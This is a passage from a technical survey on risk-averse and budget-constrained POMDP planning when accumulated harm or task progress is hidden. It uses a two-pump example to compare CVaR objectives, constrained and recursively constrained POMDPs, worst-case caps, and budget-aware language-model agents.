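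In general, $g$ depends on more of the history than the ordinary belief retains. The agent can either plan on full histories, with $g(h)$ as a reward at the end, or use a joint belief (computed as in the previous section) to calculate the expected utility of the total. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the joint belief is usually better.

### CVaR of a hidden total

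For a cost $X$, the usual formula for CVaR at level $\alpha$, the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\inf_{w}\Big\{w+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-w)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The best $w$ is the threshold at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess over that threshold. At $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean. Two runs of pump A cause a harm of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so the worst half averages 2 and the worst 80 percent averages 1.25.

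Now suppose we replace $X$ by its conditional mean $m=\mathbb{E}[X\mid h]$, the agent's best estimate of the total from its history. The function $(x-w)^+$ is convex in $x$, so Jensen's inequality gives $(m-w)^+\le\mathbb{E}[(X-w)^+\mid h]$ for every history and every $w$. Taking expectations and then the infimum over $w$ gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid h]\big)\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X).$$

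The estimate averages good and bad outcomes that the agent cannot tell apart, so its worst cases are milder than the real ones. If pump A's alarm sounds after the first run, the estimated total harm for both runs is 1.6. If the alarm stays silent, the estimate is 0.4. The worst half of these estimates averages 1.6, compared with 2 for the worst half of the real harm.

Planners normally use a cruder estimate that sums belief-averaged costs, each computed from the belief the agent held when it acted. For pump A, this gives 0.5 for the first run and 0.8 or 0.2 for the second, depending on the alarm. The total is 1.3 or 0.7, and its worst half averages 1.3. After an alarm, the agent knows that the first run was probably faulty too, but the sum still counts only 0.5 for it.

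The sum uses a different history for each term, so it isn't the conditional mean of the total, and the inequality no longer applies. With pump B, the error is in the other direction, and the sum overstates the risk. The first run is again counted as 0.5, and the second as 0.2 after an alarm or 0.8 after silence, so the worst half averages 1.3 when the real total is always 1. Silence makes a leak in the second run more likely and a leak in the first run less likely by the same amount, but the belief-averaged total includes only the increase.

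These errors can lead to bad decisions. If the alternative to pump A is a pump that always causes 1.5 units of total harm, an agent that minimises the CVaR of belief-averaged totals will choose pump A, because 1.3 is less than 1.5. But pump A causes 2 units of harm in the worst half of cases.

The agent can avoid this mistake with a joint belief. For a fixed $w$, $\mathbb{E}[(X-w)^+]$ is an ordinary expected utility of the total, so the recursion of Bäuerle and Rieder can minimise it. The agent then repeats the calculation for different values of $w$ and keeps the best:

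$$\min_\pi\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_w\Big\{w+\frac1\alpha\min_\pi\mathbb{E}^\pi\big[(X-w)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

This utility is flat below $w$, but the recursion still works in a finite problem, as it does with a hard cap. We only need to try values of $w$ that are possible totals.

In the previous section, after pump A's first run, the agent could either run it again or rent a pump that leaks exactly 0.5 units. The worst half of the actual totals averages 1.5 if the agent always rents, 1.6 if it rents only after an alarm, and 2 if it never rents. With belief-averaged totals, these averages are 1, 1 and 1.3, so renting only after an alarm looks no riskier than always renting.

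### Three risk-averse planners

In 2026, Yaacov Pariente and Vadim Indelman of the Technion published three papers on CVaR in POMDPs. None of their methods plans over a joint belief. The methods are for online planning, in which the agent has only a few seconds to simulate possible futures before each action. They represent the belief as a set of weighted sampled states, called particles.

#### CVaR of the belief-averaged total

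*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) defines the total cost as $R=\sum_t c(b_t,a_t)$, where $c(b_t,a_t)$ is the belief-averaged cost, and evaluates $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)$ for a given policy. $R$ is random only because the agent's future beliefs depend on which signals it receives.

Their aim is to make the evaluation faster by simulating a simplified model of the problem. Suppose $R'$ is the total in the simplified model, the distribution functions of $R$ and $R'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon<\alpha$ at every point, and neither total can exceed $d$. Then

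$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,d+\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}(R').$$

The upper bound assigns the largest possible total to a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability and uses the simplified model for the rest of the tail. There is a matching lower bound. If one action's lower bound is higher than another's upper bound, the agent can discard the worse action without simulating the full model.

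The discrepancy $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the expected differences between the two models at each step, so the bounds tend to get looser over long runs. Sampling loosens them further. With 1,000 simulated totals and a permitted failure probability of 1 percent, the sampling term is 0.048. At $\alpha=0.1$, the upper bound therefore becomes trivial once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.052 over the whole run. Estimating $\varepsilon$ is practical only when the simplification is limited to the observation model. In that case, the agent can compute the differences in advance at a sample of states and reweight them while planning.

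Even a trivial bound can be useful. In one illustration, a safe path costs about 2 and a path through an obstacle about 200. With $\varepsilon=\alpha=0.1$, the bounds reduce to the smallest and largest simulated totals, but these still separate the two paths, and each bound holds with probability at least 0.89. Pariente and Indelman also report substantial speedups on several test problems. However, all the guarantees concern the belief-averaged total, so tighter bounds would bring the agent closer to 1.3 for pump A, not 2.

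#### Iterated CVaR

It is harder to find a good policy for this objective than to evaluate a given one. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, say that the recursive equations for the CVaR of a total are hard to compute in practice, and they choose iterated CVaR because it is cheaper. It applies CVaR again at every step:

$$V_t(b_t)=c(b_t,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V_{t+1}(b_{t+1})\big].$$

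Iterated CVaR applies CVaR to the value of the next belief. The agent assumes at every step that the next signal will be among the worst, but it still averages the cost of the current step over the belief. For three runs of pump A with the alarm, iterated CVaR over the worst half gives 2.24, compared with 2.1 for the CVaR of the belief-averaged total. Both are below 3, the average of the worst half of the real totals, because both average over the fault.

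The paper gives bounds on the estimation error for a fixed policy and for a search over all actions. Both errors tend to 0 as the number of simulated beliefs grows, but errors can grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$ at each level of the search. With five steps left and $\alpha=0.1$, one factor in the bound is

$$5+4\times10+3\times100+2\times1000+10000=12345,$$

compared with 15 at $\alpha=1$.

Pariente and Indelman adapted POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, two widely used planners that search a tree of simulated futures. They had to change how the planners explore actions and update values, because the existing rules are designed for averages. In 200 episodes per planner at $\alpha=0.1$, iterated CVaR fell by 17 percent for POMCPOW and 37 percent for PFT-DPW on LaserTag, a pursuit task with noisy range sensing. It fell by 35 and 51 percent, respectively, on LightDark, a navigation task where the quality of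 position readings depends on the robot's location.

These figures measure the objective the adapted planners optimised, so they don't show how much the real harm fell. The measurement was also rough. It looked only three steps ahead and used five simulated beliefs for each action, so the worst tenth was just the largest of five values.

#### CVaR of each step's cost

The most recent of the three papers applies CVaR to the uncertainty that the other two average away. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, replace the belief-averaged cost by

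$$c_\alpha(b_t,a_t)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[c(s,a_t)\big],\qquad s\sim b_t,$$

and then minimise the expected sum of these step costs. The random variable is the cost of the current step, given what the agent knows at that time. If one tenth of the belief is on states where an action causes a collision, then at $\alpha=0.1$ the agent treats the action as if it would certainly cause one.

They give two reasons for this choice. It directly targets the agent's uncertainty about its current state, and it leaves the rest of the planning problem unchanged. The objective is still an expected sum, so any standard POMDP planner can optimise it once the planner's cost calculation is replaced.

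This also improves the error bounds. Given a set of particles, the planner computes the step cost exactly, so the only sampling error comes from averaging over future beliefs, and the bound on it doesn't depend on $\alpha$. With five steps left, the factor that was 12,345 for iterated CVaR is 15 for any $\alpha$. Replacing the true belief with particles adds another error, in which $1/\alpha$ appears once and doesn't compound. However, at $\alpha=0.1$ and 95 percent confidence, the formula for that guarantee requires about 6,000 particles even for a single step under the most favourable conditions. The experiments used 200, and Pariente and Indelman describe the theoretical requirement as conservative.

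The experiments compared the three objectives at $\alpha=0.1$ on four tasks, with 500 episodes per planner. The authors tuned every planner to minimise the step-wise CVaR objective, so scores on that objective favour their own method. The average number of dangerous events per episode is a more independent measure:

| Task and event | Base planner | Expected cost | Iterated CVaR | Step-wise CVaR |
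|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, obstacle hits | POMCPOW | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| | PFT-DPW | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Pushing an object, collisions | POMCPOW | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| | PFT-DPW | 2.83 | 3.60 | 1.78 |
| LaserTag, steps in danger areas | POMCPOW | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| | PFT-DPW | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| PacMan, ghost collisions | POMCPOW | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | PFT-DPW | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

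Step-wise CVaR was safer than expected cost in every row. Iterated CVaR was less consistent. It was slightly safer than step-wise CVaR in two rows but less safe than expected cost in two others. In the pushing task, where the object has to pass near an obstacle, the step-wise planners were safer but reached the goal in only 27 to 33 percent of episodes, compared with 64 to 68 percent for the expected-cost planners. Iterated CVaR with POMCPOW reached it in 71 percent, with fewer collisions than expected cost.

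The large improvement on LaserTag comes at least partly from random penalties rather than uncertainty about the state. Each step in a danger area earns 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1, which averages to 0. An agent that minimises expected cost therefore has no reason to avoid these areas, even if it knows exactly where it is.

Pariente and Indelman also claim that their planners had the best CVaR of the total in all four tasks. Their figures support this among the versions of PFT-DPW, but across all the planners, iterated CVaR with POMCPOW had the best figure in every task except pushing, though its lead on LaserTag was only 0.1. They computed these totals from belief-averaged costs too, so the comparison doesn't show which planner best controls the tail of the real total.

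### The planners on the two pumps

We can use the pumps to compare each objective with the real harm. The table shows the values for two undiscounted runs at $\alpha=0.5$. Iterated CVaR equals the CVaR of the belief-averaged total here because only one signal arrives before the last action.

| Objective | A, no alarm | B, no alarm | A, alarm | B, alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the real total | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
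| CVaR of the belief-averaged total, or iterated CVaR | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Step-wise CVaR | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Without the alarm, the belief-averaged total is certain to be 1 for both pumps, so applying CVaR to it changes nothing. Step-wise CVaR uses only the worst half of the belief in each run, where the pump is faulty, so it adds 1 per run. The resulting total of 2 is correct for pump A but twice the correct value for pump B, which cannot be faulty in both runs.

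With the alarm, step-wise CVaR also underestimates the risk of pump A. It still charges 1 for the first run. For the second run it charges 1 after an alarm, when the probability of a fault is 0.8, and 0.4 after silence, when the probability is 0.2. The average of these is 0.7. The alarm hasn't made the pump any safer, but the objective has fallen from 2 to 1.7. Pariente and Indelman prove the general inequality behind this drop, which is that the average of the conditional CVaRs is never larger than the overall CVaR:

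$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X\mid h)\big]\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X).$$

The overall worst half can consist mostly of cases where the alarm sounded. The conditional version must take half of its cases from each signal, so it includes some milder ones.

They acknowledge that their objective doesn't directly control the tail of the total cost and may underestimate it when costs are strongly correlated over time. For a fixed sequence of actions, correlation alone cannot cause an underestimate, because the CVaR of a sum is never larger than the sum of the CVaRs. If the agent receives no informative signals, step-wise CVaR is therefore correct or too high. It can be too low only when signals split the belief, as the alarm does.

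Step-wise CVaR is still a reasonable objective if each exposure to danger matters in itself, as with a robot that should avoid any step likely to end in a collision. If the accumulated harm matters instead, an agent using any of the three objectives has no reason to prefer pump B to pump A. An agent with a joint belief would choose pump B, whose worst-half total is half as large.

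## Risk budgets the agent cannot read

An agent with a risk budget must keep a total, such as leaked fluid or damage to its wheels, under a limit while it pursues some other goal. The budget can limit the expected total, limit the probability that the total exceeds a cap, or require that no possible run exceeds the cap. An agent that can read the total can plan for any of these constraints by treating the total as part of the state. If the total is hidden, what the agent must track depends on the constraint.

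The table applies each constraint to two runs of a pump without an alarm.

| Constraint on total harm | What the agent tracks | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most 1 | The belief and a known allowance | 1, allowed | 1, allowed |
| Probability of exceeding 1 is at most 0.1 | The joint belief | 0.5, forbidden | 0, allowed |
| No possible total above 1 | The largest possible total for each hidden state | 2, forbidden | 1, allowed |

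### A limit on the expected total

A constrained POMDP, or C-POMDP, is a POMDP in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost at or below a limit $\hat c$. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study a version in which the agent's history contains only actions and signals, so the agent never sees what an action has cost. For this constraint it doesn't have to. The constraint is on the expectation of a sum, so belief-averaged costs give the right value, and the agent can work out how much of the limit is left:

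$$d_0=\hat c,\qquad d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Here $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the belief-averaged cost of the latest action, and dividing by the discount factor converts the allowance to the units of the next step. With a limit of 1 and no discounting, the allowance after pump A's first run is 0.5, although the run leaked either 1 unit or nothing. The agent always knows its allowance, even though it never knows the cost it has actually incurred, so it can plan on the pair $(b_t,d_t)$, which has the Markov property.

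The best policy for a C-POMDP may have to randomise. Suppose that every run of pump A earns a reward, there is no alarm, and the limit on expected cost is 0.75. One run has an expected cost of 0.5 and two have 1, so the best policy runs the pump once and then tosses a coin to decide whether to run it again.

### A limit on the probability of exceeding a cap

To limit the probability that the total exceeds a cap, the agent needs the joint belief $\mu$. This probability is the expected value of a step function, so the agent can compute it for any given policy with the same backward recursion as other expected utilities. To plan under a limit $\Delta$, the agent must also divide the permitted risk among the signals it might receive, assigning a risk $\Delta_o$ to each signal $o$ such that $\sum_o\Pr(o\mid\mu,a)\,\Delta_o\le\Delta$. Unlike CVaR, this constraint ignores how far the total exceeds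 the cap.

#### Execution risk

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) defined a related constraint on states instead of totals. In their chance-constrained POMDPs, some states count as violations, and the execution risk is the probability that the agent enters one during the run. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) shows that a cap on a total fits this form if each state also records the time and the total so far. A state at the final step then counts as a violation if its total is on the wrong side of the threshold.

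An agent that adds up execution risk step by step has to avoid counting the same violation twice. It can do this with a belief conditioned on something it may not have observed, namely that it has stayed safe so far. Let $b$ be the belief given the history and given that every earlier state was safe, and let $r(b)$ be the probability under $b$ that the current state is a violation. Then

$$\mathrm{ER}(b)=r(b)+\big(1-r(b)\big)\sum_o\Pr(o\mid\tilde b,a)\,\mathrm{ER}\big(\tilde b^{\,a,o}\big),$$

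where $\tilde b$ is $b$ with the violating states removed and the rest rescaled to add up to 1.

For example, suppose pump A's alarm stayed silent after the first run and then broke, and the agent plans two more runs under a cap of 1. The second run exceeds the cap with probability 0.2. If it doesn't, the pump must be sound, so the probability of a fault is 0 under the safe belief and the third run adds no risk. The execution risk is therefore 0.2. An agent that used its ordinary belief for the third run would still put the probability of a fault at 0.2 and calculate the execution risk as $0.2+0.8\times0.2=0.36$.

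The safe belief is only for this calculation. An agent deciding whether to repair the pump should use its ordinary belief, unless it would notice a violation as soon as it happened, as Hou and colleagues assume. In that case the two beliefs are the same until the agent notices one. We can also treat whether a violation has happened yet as a hidden tracker with two values, "yes" and "no". The safe belief is then the "no" part of the joint belief, rescaled to sum to one.

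#### Planning with a risk bound

Santana and colleagues' algorithm, RAO*, searches over beliefs for the best deterministic policy. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that it can seriously underestimate the risk if it stops early, because it uses optimistic estimates for the parts of the problem it hasn't explored. In their example, the permitted risk is 2/3. When the search stops, RAO* estimates its current policy's risk at 1/4, but any deterministic policy that makes the same choice has a true risk of 3/4.

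In the RAMCP algorithm, the agent maximises its expected discounted payoff, subject to a limit $\alpha$ on the probability that the payoff falls below a threshold. RAMCP simulates many possible futures, and whenever one reaches the threshold, it adds that history, with its exact beliefs and probabilities, to a tree. Each node stores an upper bound on the lowest risk the agent can achieve from there. The bound starts at 1, the most pessimistic value, and falls as RAMCP finds more successful histories.

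RAMCP chooses an action by solving a linear program over the tree. The solution gives a probability for each action and a permitted risk for each signal that might follow. After the agent acts and receives reward $R$, the threshold becomes $(\text{threshold} - R)/\gamma$, and the permitted risk becomes the one assigned to the signal that arrived. If the first search ends with an upper bound of $u$, the probability of falling short is at most the larger of $u$ and $\alpha$. When RAMCP can't find a policy within the limit, it can report this, and it switches to minimising the risk.

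All of this assumes that the agent observes its rewards. If it doesn't, the same history can be consistent with both runs that reach the threshold and runs that don't. Chatterjee and colleagues note that RAMCP would then have to maintain beliefs over the accumulated payoff, which would take more computation, but they did not implement that version.

The tests of RAMCP used mazes where a robot knows neither its exact position nor its heading and can attempt tasks that sometimes end in a penalty. The larger maze had 67,584 states. The robot had five seconds to plan its first step and a tenth of a second for each later one. Average payoff tended to fall as the permitted risk fell, with some exceptions where the planner probably ran out of time. Randomised policies did much better than deterministic ones. At a permitted risk of 0.41 in the larger maze, the average payoff was about 1,167 with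 randomisation and 645 without it. In a smaller maze, at a permitted risk of 0.3, it was 696 with randomisation and 107 without.

### Whether the limit applies once or at every history

Suppose pump A has its alarm again, the cap is 1, and the probability of exceeding the cap may be at most 0.1. The agent runs the pump once and runs it a second time only if the alarm stays silent. Silence has probability 0.5, and after silence the pump is faulty with probability 0.2, so at the start the probability of exceeding the cap is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, which is within the limit. Once the alarm has stayed silent, the probability rises to 0.2, which is above the limit.

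Both calculations are correct. If 1,000 pumping stations followed this policy, about 500 would receive no signal and run their pump again, and about 100 of those would exceed the cap. That is a tenth of all stations and a fifth of those that ran the pump twice.

One can argue that the limit should apply only once, at the start. A designer who permits a risk of 0.1 accepts about 100 failures in 1,000 stations, and this policy causes no more than that. If the limit applied again after the signal, no station could run its pump a second time, because the risk is 0.2 after silence and 0.8 after an alarm. The designer would lose 500 runs to prevent failures that the original limit allowed. The agent contradicts itself only if it forgets how it divided the risk, with 0.2 for silence and 0 for an alarm, and resets the limit to 0.1. RAMCP keeps track of this division by carrying the permitted risk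 forward.

The argument for applying the limit at every history is that people at a station where the alarm stayed silent face a risk of 0.2, even if other stations stopped after one run. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that must keep its expected wheel damage at or below 5. Tunnel A offers a higher reward than tunnel B but has a 50 percent chance of rocks, which would cause 10 units of damage. A sensor that is right 80 percent of the time detects rocks in tunnel A, which raises the expected damage there to 8. The best C-POMDP policy still sends the rover into tunnel A, because the expected damage would have been 2 if the sensor had detected no rocks, and the average of 8 and 2 meets the limit of 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

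The policy can also fail if the rover replans on the way. In a simplified version of the cave, always taking tunnel A earns 12, and choosing the safe option from the start earns 10. If the rover enters the cave intending to take tunnel A but solves the problem again after detecting rocks, it will choose B and earn less than it would have from the safe option.

#### Recursively constrained POMDPs

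Ho and colleagues address this with the recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP), which requires the expected future cost to stay within the allowance $d_t$ at every history the policy can reach. If the expected-harm limit is 1, the allowance after pump A's first run is 0.5. The agent may run the pump again if no alarm sounds, since the expected harm of a second run is then 0.2, but not if an alarm sounds, since it is then 0.8.

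If any policy meets these constraints, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. The limit applies again after each action, so if a policy chooses at random between two actions, each must fit the allowance by itself. The agent therefore loses nothing by always taking the more rewarding one. The limit also rules out the coin toss from the earlier example, because a second run would leave an allowance of $-0.25$.

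The ARCS algorithm builds a tree of possible histories. It first computes a policy that minimizes expected cost and uses it wherever the tree ends. Each node stores a belief, an allowance, and upper and lower bounds on future reward and cost. ARCS removes a node if its lower bound on cost exceeds its allowance. Any solution ARCS returns satisfies the constraint at every history and is within a chosen error of the best, but on some problems the algorithm never stops.

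In six test problems, ARCS never exceeded its budget, while CGCP, a standard C-POMDP algorithm, exceeded it in 36 to 75 percent of trials. The amount of reward ARCS gave up varied. In the simplified cave, ARCS earned 10 and CGCP 12. In one version of RockSample, where a rover looks for valuable rocks, ARCS earned 11.77 and CGCP 11.98, but in a larger version they earned 6.61 and 10.78. Replanning with CGCP at every step lowered its reward in five of the six problems, and it still exceeded the budget in five of the six. In the smallest version of RockSample, replanning raised the share of trials that exceeded the budget from 51 to 78 percent.

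ARCS is slower than methods that don't track an allowance, because it treats the same belief with two different allowances as two separate cases. On one version of RockSample, with the limit set too high to matter, ARCS reached a guaranteed reward of 14.9 after five minutes of computation, compared with 23.9 for a standard unconstrained planner.

These violation rates measure damage averaged over the agent's belief, not actual damage. A rover that enters tunnel A after detecting no rocks stays within its allowance, yet it has a 20 percent chance of damage worth 10, twice the limit. Ho and colleagues accept violations caused by uncertainty about the state and regard their constraint as a compromise between a single limit at the start and a worst-case limit.

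#### Later signals about past costs

The allowance also isn't updated when later signals change the estimate of earlier harm. Suppose the expected-harm limit for pump A is 1.4. The first run reduces the allowance to 0.9, and a second run after an alarm has an expected harm of 0.8, so the RC-POMDP permits it. But the alarm also raises the expected harm of the first run to 0.8, so the expected total is 1.6, over the limit. An agent could correct for this by storing the average total harm for each hidden state.

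Leaving the allowance as it is has an advantage. Only the agent's own actions change it, so bad news about the past can never put the agent in breach. A limit on the probability of exceeding a cap lacks this protection if it applies at every history. Suppose someone reads an exact harm gauge at the end of the run. The probability that the total exceeded the cap is then either 0 or 1, so a limit of 0.1 at every history, including the last, forbids any policy that could ever exceed the cap. The better the agent's information, the closer such a limit comes to a worst-case constraint. One solution is to limit only the risk of a first violation from now on, computed with the safe belief. An agent that can stop without causing further harm can always respect that limit.

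### A cap that no run may exceed

If no possible run may exceed the cap, probabilities no longer matter, except for whether they are zero. For each hidden state $y$, the agent needs $M(y)$, the largest total that is consistent with its history and with the hidden state now being $y$. At the start, $M(y)$ is 0 for every possible hidden state and $-\infty$ for the rest. After action $a$ and the new visible part $x'$,

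$$M'(y')=\max_{y:\;q(x',y'\mid x,y,a)>0}\big[M(y)+c(x,y,a)\big],$$

with $-\infty$ if no $y$ qualifies. This is the joint-belief update with maxima in place of sums.

After one run of pump A, $M$ is 1 for the faulty state and 0 for the sound state. The alarm doesn't change these values, because it can be wrong in both directions and so rules out neither state. A second run could bring the total to 2, so a cap of 1 forbids it. With a cap of 20, the agent may run the pump 20 times. If the alarm stayed silent every time, the probability of a fault would be less than one in a trillion, but the constraint would still forbid a 21st run.

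After one run of pump B, $M$ is 1 for sound and 0 for faulty. A sound pump leaks nothing on the second run and a faulty one leaks 1, so the total is then 1 either way. An agent that stored only the overall worst total of 1 and added the worst possible leak of 1 would get 2 and wrongly forbid the second run.

#### Minimising the largest possible total

*On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2022) develops this calculation for an agent that minimises its largest possible total cost over a fixed number of steps. The theory covers hidden totals because costs may depend on the hidden state and the agent remembers only observations and actions. The agent stores $M(y)$ minus the largest $M$ over all hidden states. It can drop the largest value because it raises every possible outcome equally and so doesn't affect the choice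 of action. With a fixed cap, the agent would also have to store the largest value, because it determines how much of the budget is left.

The agent could instead store the full set of possible pairs of hidden state and total, but there are far more such sets than there are summaries with one total per hidden state. For 3 hidden states and 10 possible totals, Dave and colleagues count $2^{30}$ sets, about a billion, compared with $10^3$, or 1,000, of the simpler summaries.

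The agent can also use coarser summaries with a bounded loss. If each summary is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in the paper's measure, and costs and values change no faster than their inputs, the largest possible total cost over $T+1$ steps is at most $(4+6T)\varepsilon$ above the optimum. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $T=10$, the bound is 6.4.

In their numerical example, an agent pursues a target across a grid, with a penalty of 0.5 for each diagonal move and a final penalty based on its distance from the target. Until the last step, penalties depend only on the agent's own moves, so it knows the running total and has to track only where the target could be. The example therefore doesn't test the case where the total is hidden. Planning with coarser positions was about two to nine times faster from six different starts. From one of them, the coarse method gave a worst-case total of 8.5, but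 the best achievable worst case was 9.5, so an agent could not rely on the coarse figure as a guarantee.

#### Guaranteed payoffs

Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, combine a worst-case constraint with ordinary optimisation. The agent maximises its expected discounted payoff among policies whose payoff is at least $t$ on every possible run. After $n$ steps with history $h$, the payoff it still has to earn is

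$$\mathrm{rem}(h)=\frac{t-\text{(lowest payoff so far consistent with } h)}{\gamma^n}.$$

To decide whether an action is safe, the agent compares this number with what it can guarantee from now on. The guarantee depends only on which states are possible, so the agent can compute it in advance for each set of possible states, as in a game where an opponent chooses the signals.

In one example, a robot mines ore that is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 otherwise. Success earns a reward of 100, halved for every step taken. Using the type 1 tool immediately has an expected reward of 45 but could earn nothing, while using a sensor first guarantees 25. A third option, a cautious tool, works with probability 0.6 and otherwise has no effect. If the reward must be at least 5, the best policy tries the cautious tool up to twice and uses the sensor if both attempts fail. This gives an expected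 reward of 37 and a minimum of 6.25.

A failed attempt reveals nothing about the ore, so the robot's belief is the same after one failure as after two, yet it should act differently. After one failure, it still has to earn 10 in current units, and it can guarantee 12.5 even if it tries again and fails, so another attempt is safe. After two failures, it has to earn 20, and another attempt is too risky. The ordinary belief therefore isn't enough to choose the right action, even though the robot can see its rewards.

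The full method relies on visible rewards. With hidden rewards, computing the best guarantee is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some infinite sequence drawn from given numbers has exactly a given discounted sum. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem. An agent can still compute a lower bound on the guarantee and follow the same rule. The rule remains safe but can be too strict, because it combines the worst past with the worst future even when the two can't occur in the same run, as with pump B.

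The G-POMCP planner considers only safe actions, both in simulation and when it acts. The guarantee therefore holds even if the planner's estimate of the belief is poor. On a version of RockSample with 10,207 states, it needed about three minutes of preparation and then 0.8 seconds per action. The average payoff was about 15.7 for guarantees up to 6 and 11.3 for guarantees above 6.5. In a maze, raising the guarantee from 0 to 5,150 reduced the average payoff from about 7,137 to 6,161.

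### Budgets of visible spending

Many budgets limit something the agent can count, such as money or the number of steps, so it needs no belief about the total.

In *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023), Vora, Grussing and colleagues plan maintenance for a building whose components deteriorate unseen between inspections. Their budgeted POMDP includes the money spent so far in the state. They assume the agent can always observe this amount, which is reasonable because the price of an inspection or a replacement depends only on the action. They warn that if costs depended on the hidden state, an agent using an earlier method for fully observed problems could exceed its budget without knowing it.

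Vora and colleagues divide the budget among the components, then plan for each one separately. For 20 components over up to 100 years, their division gave a combined time to failure of 1,510 years, compared with 1,355 for a division based on replacement cost and average lifetime. They treat a component's value as a concave function of its budget, so each extra unit of money adds less than the one before. They prove concavity only for components whose condition is visible and deteriorates at a fixed rate, but report that it often holds more generally.

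*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that work through a task over many turns. The budget limits turns, calls to other software, or tokens (the pieces of text a model generates). After every turn, the system subtracts the exact cost and shows the agent its total and remaining budget in plain language. This makes the problem a POMDP with a budget tracker the agent can see.

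Agents that knew their budget didn't always keep to it. Lamb and colleagues tested two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests in simulated apps by writing code. Before further training, the larger model completed 37 percent of tasks within a budget of 36 turns, and the smaller one completed 19 percent. Training on task success alone helped, but the agents still often overspent. Training that also penalised overspending generally led to more successes within budget and fewer overruns, including at budgets the agents hadn't seen in training. These agents also made more software calls per turn when they had 10 turns (about 1.9) than when they had 32 (1.5 or 1.6).

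The choice of penalty affected how often agents succeeded within budget. A simple rule that gave no reward for any run over budget came within 3.3 percentage points of the best method on average. Giving such runs a reward of $-1$ generally produced the fewest overruns, though no method prevented them all. Its average gap was 6 points, perhaps because the agents became too cautious near the limit. The smallest average gap, 2.9 points, came from a method that combined a penalty for the size of an overrun with one that adapted to how often the agent overspent.

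If a single limit on overspending covers all the budgets used in training, an agent can overspend the tight ones and compensate on the generous ones, much as the rover offsets a bad sensor reading with a good one. Lamb and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each budget in the two methods that learn a penalty from how often the agent overspends.

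## Tracking task progress when events are detected with error

Progress on a task can be hidden, just as a total can. In the coffee task, a robot that sometimes fails to recognise coffee doesn't know whether its reward machine has moved from $u_0$ to $u_1$. The tracker has only a few possible values, so the joint belief stays small. Tracking is still difficult because a real robot detects events with sensors or trained classifiers, whose mistakes tend to repeat.

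Li and colleagues study an agent in a POMDP whose reward machine depends on a labelling function $L$ that the agent cannot query. The agent instead has a detector, which can be any function that takes the observable history and returns a possibly wrong estimate of something relevant to the task, such as whether the robot has just picked up coffee. The agent receives its true rewards during training but not after deployment.

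### What a better detector can change

Li and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the pair of environment state and machine state. The exact joint belief therefore follows from Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s',u')\;\propto\;O(s',a,o)\sum_{(s,u):\;\delta_u(u,\,L(s,a,s'))=u'}T(s,a,s')\,b(s,u).$$

This is the joint-belief update with a machine state in place of the total. With 10 environment states and 5 machine states, the belief consists of 50 probabilities. The agent has to know $T$, $O$ and $L$ to compute the update, but a robot that sees the world through a camera usually has no usable version of any of them.

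The detector doesn't appear in the formula, and their next result is that the choice of detector doesn't affect optimal behaviour. A detector's output is a function of the history, which the agent already has, so a policy that uses one detector can be rewritten to use another, or none. A good detector makes a good policy easier to learn, but it adds no information. (If it came with a sensor of its own, the agent would receive new signals, and the problem would be a different one.)

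Observing the true labels doesn't change the best policy in an MDP, because the agent sees the state and the labels are already a function of its history. In a POMDP, the labels can give the agent new information about the hidden state. In Li and colleagues' counterexample, which resembles pump A, a hidden state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes, and the signals carry no information about it. The agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the state, but it can only guess, so it earns 0.5 per step on average. If it could see a label that holds only in state 0, it would know the state after one step and earn 1 on every step from then on.

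### Estimating the machine state

Li and colleagues divide the agent into a module that estimates the machine state from the detector's outputs and a policy that acts on the history and the estimate. They compare three estimation methods.

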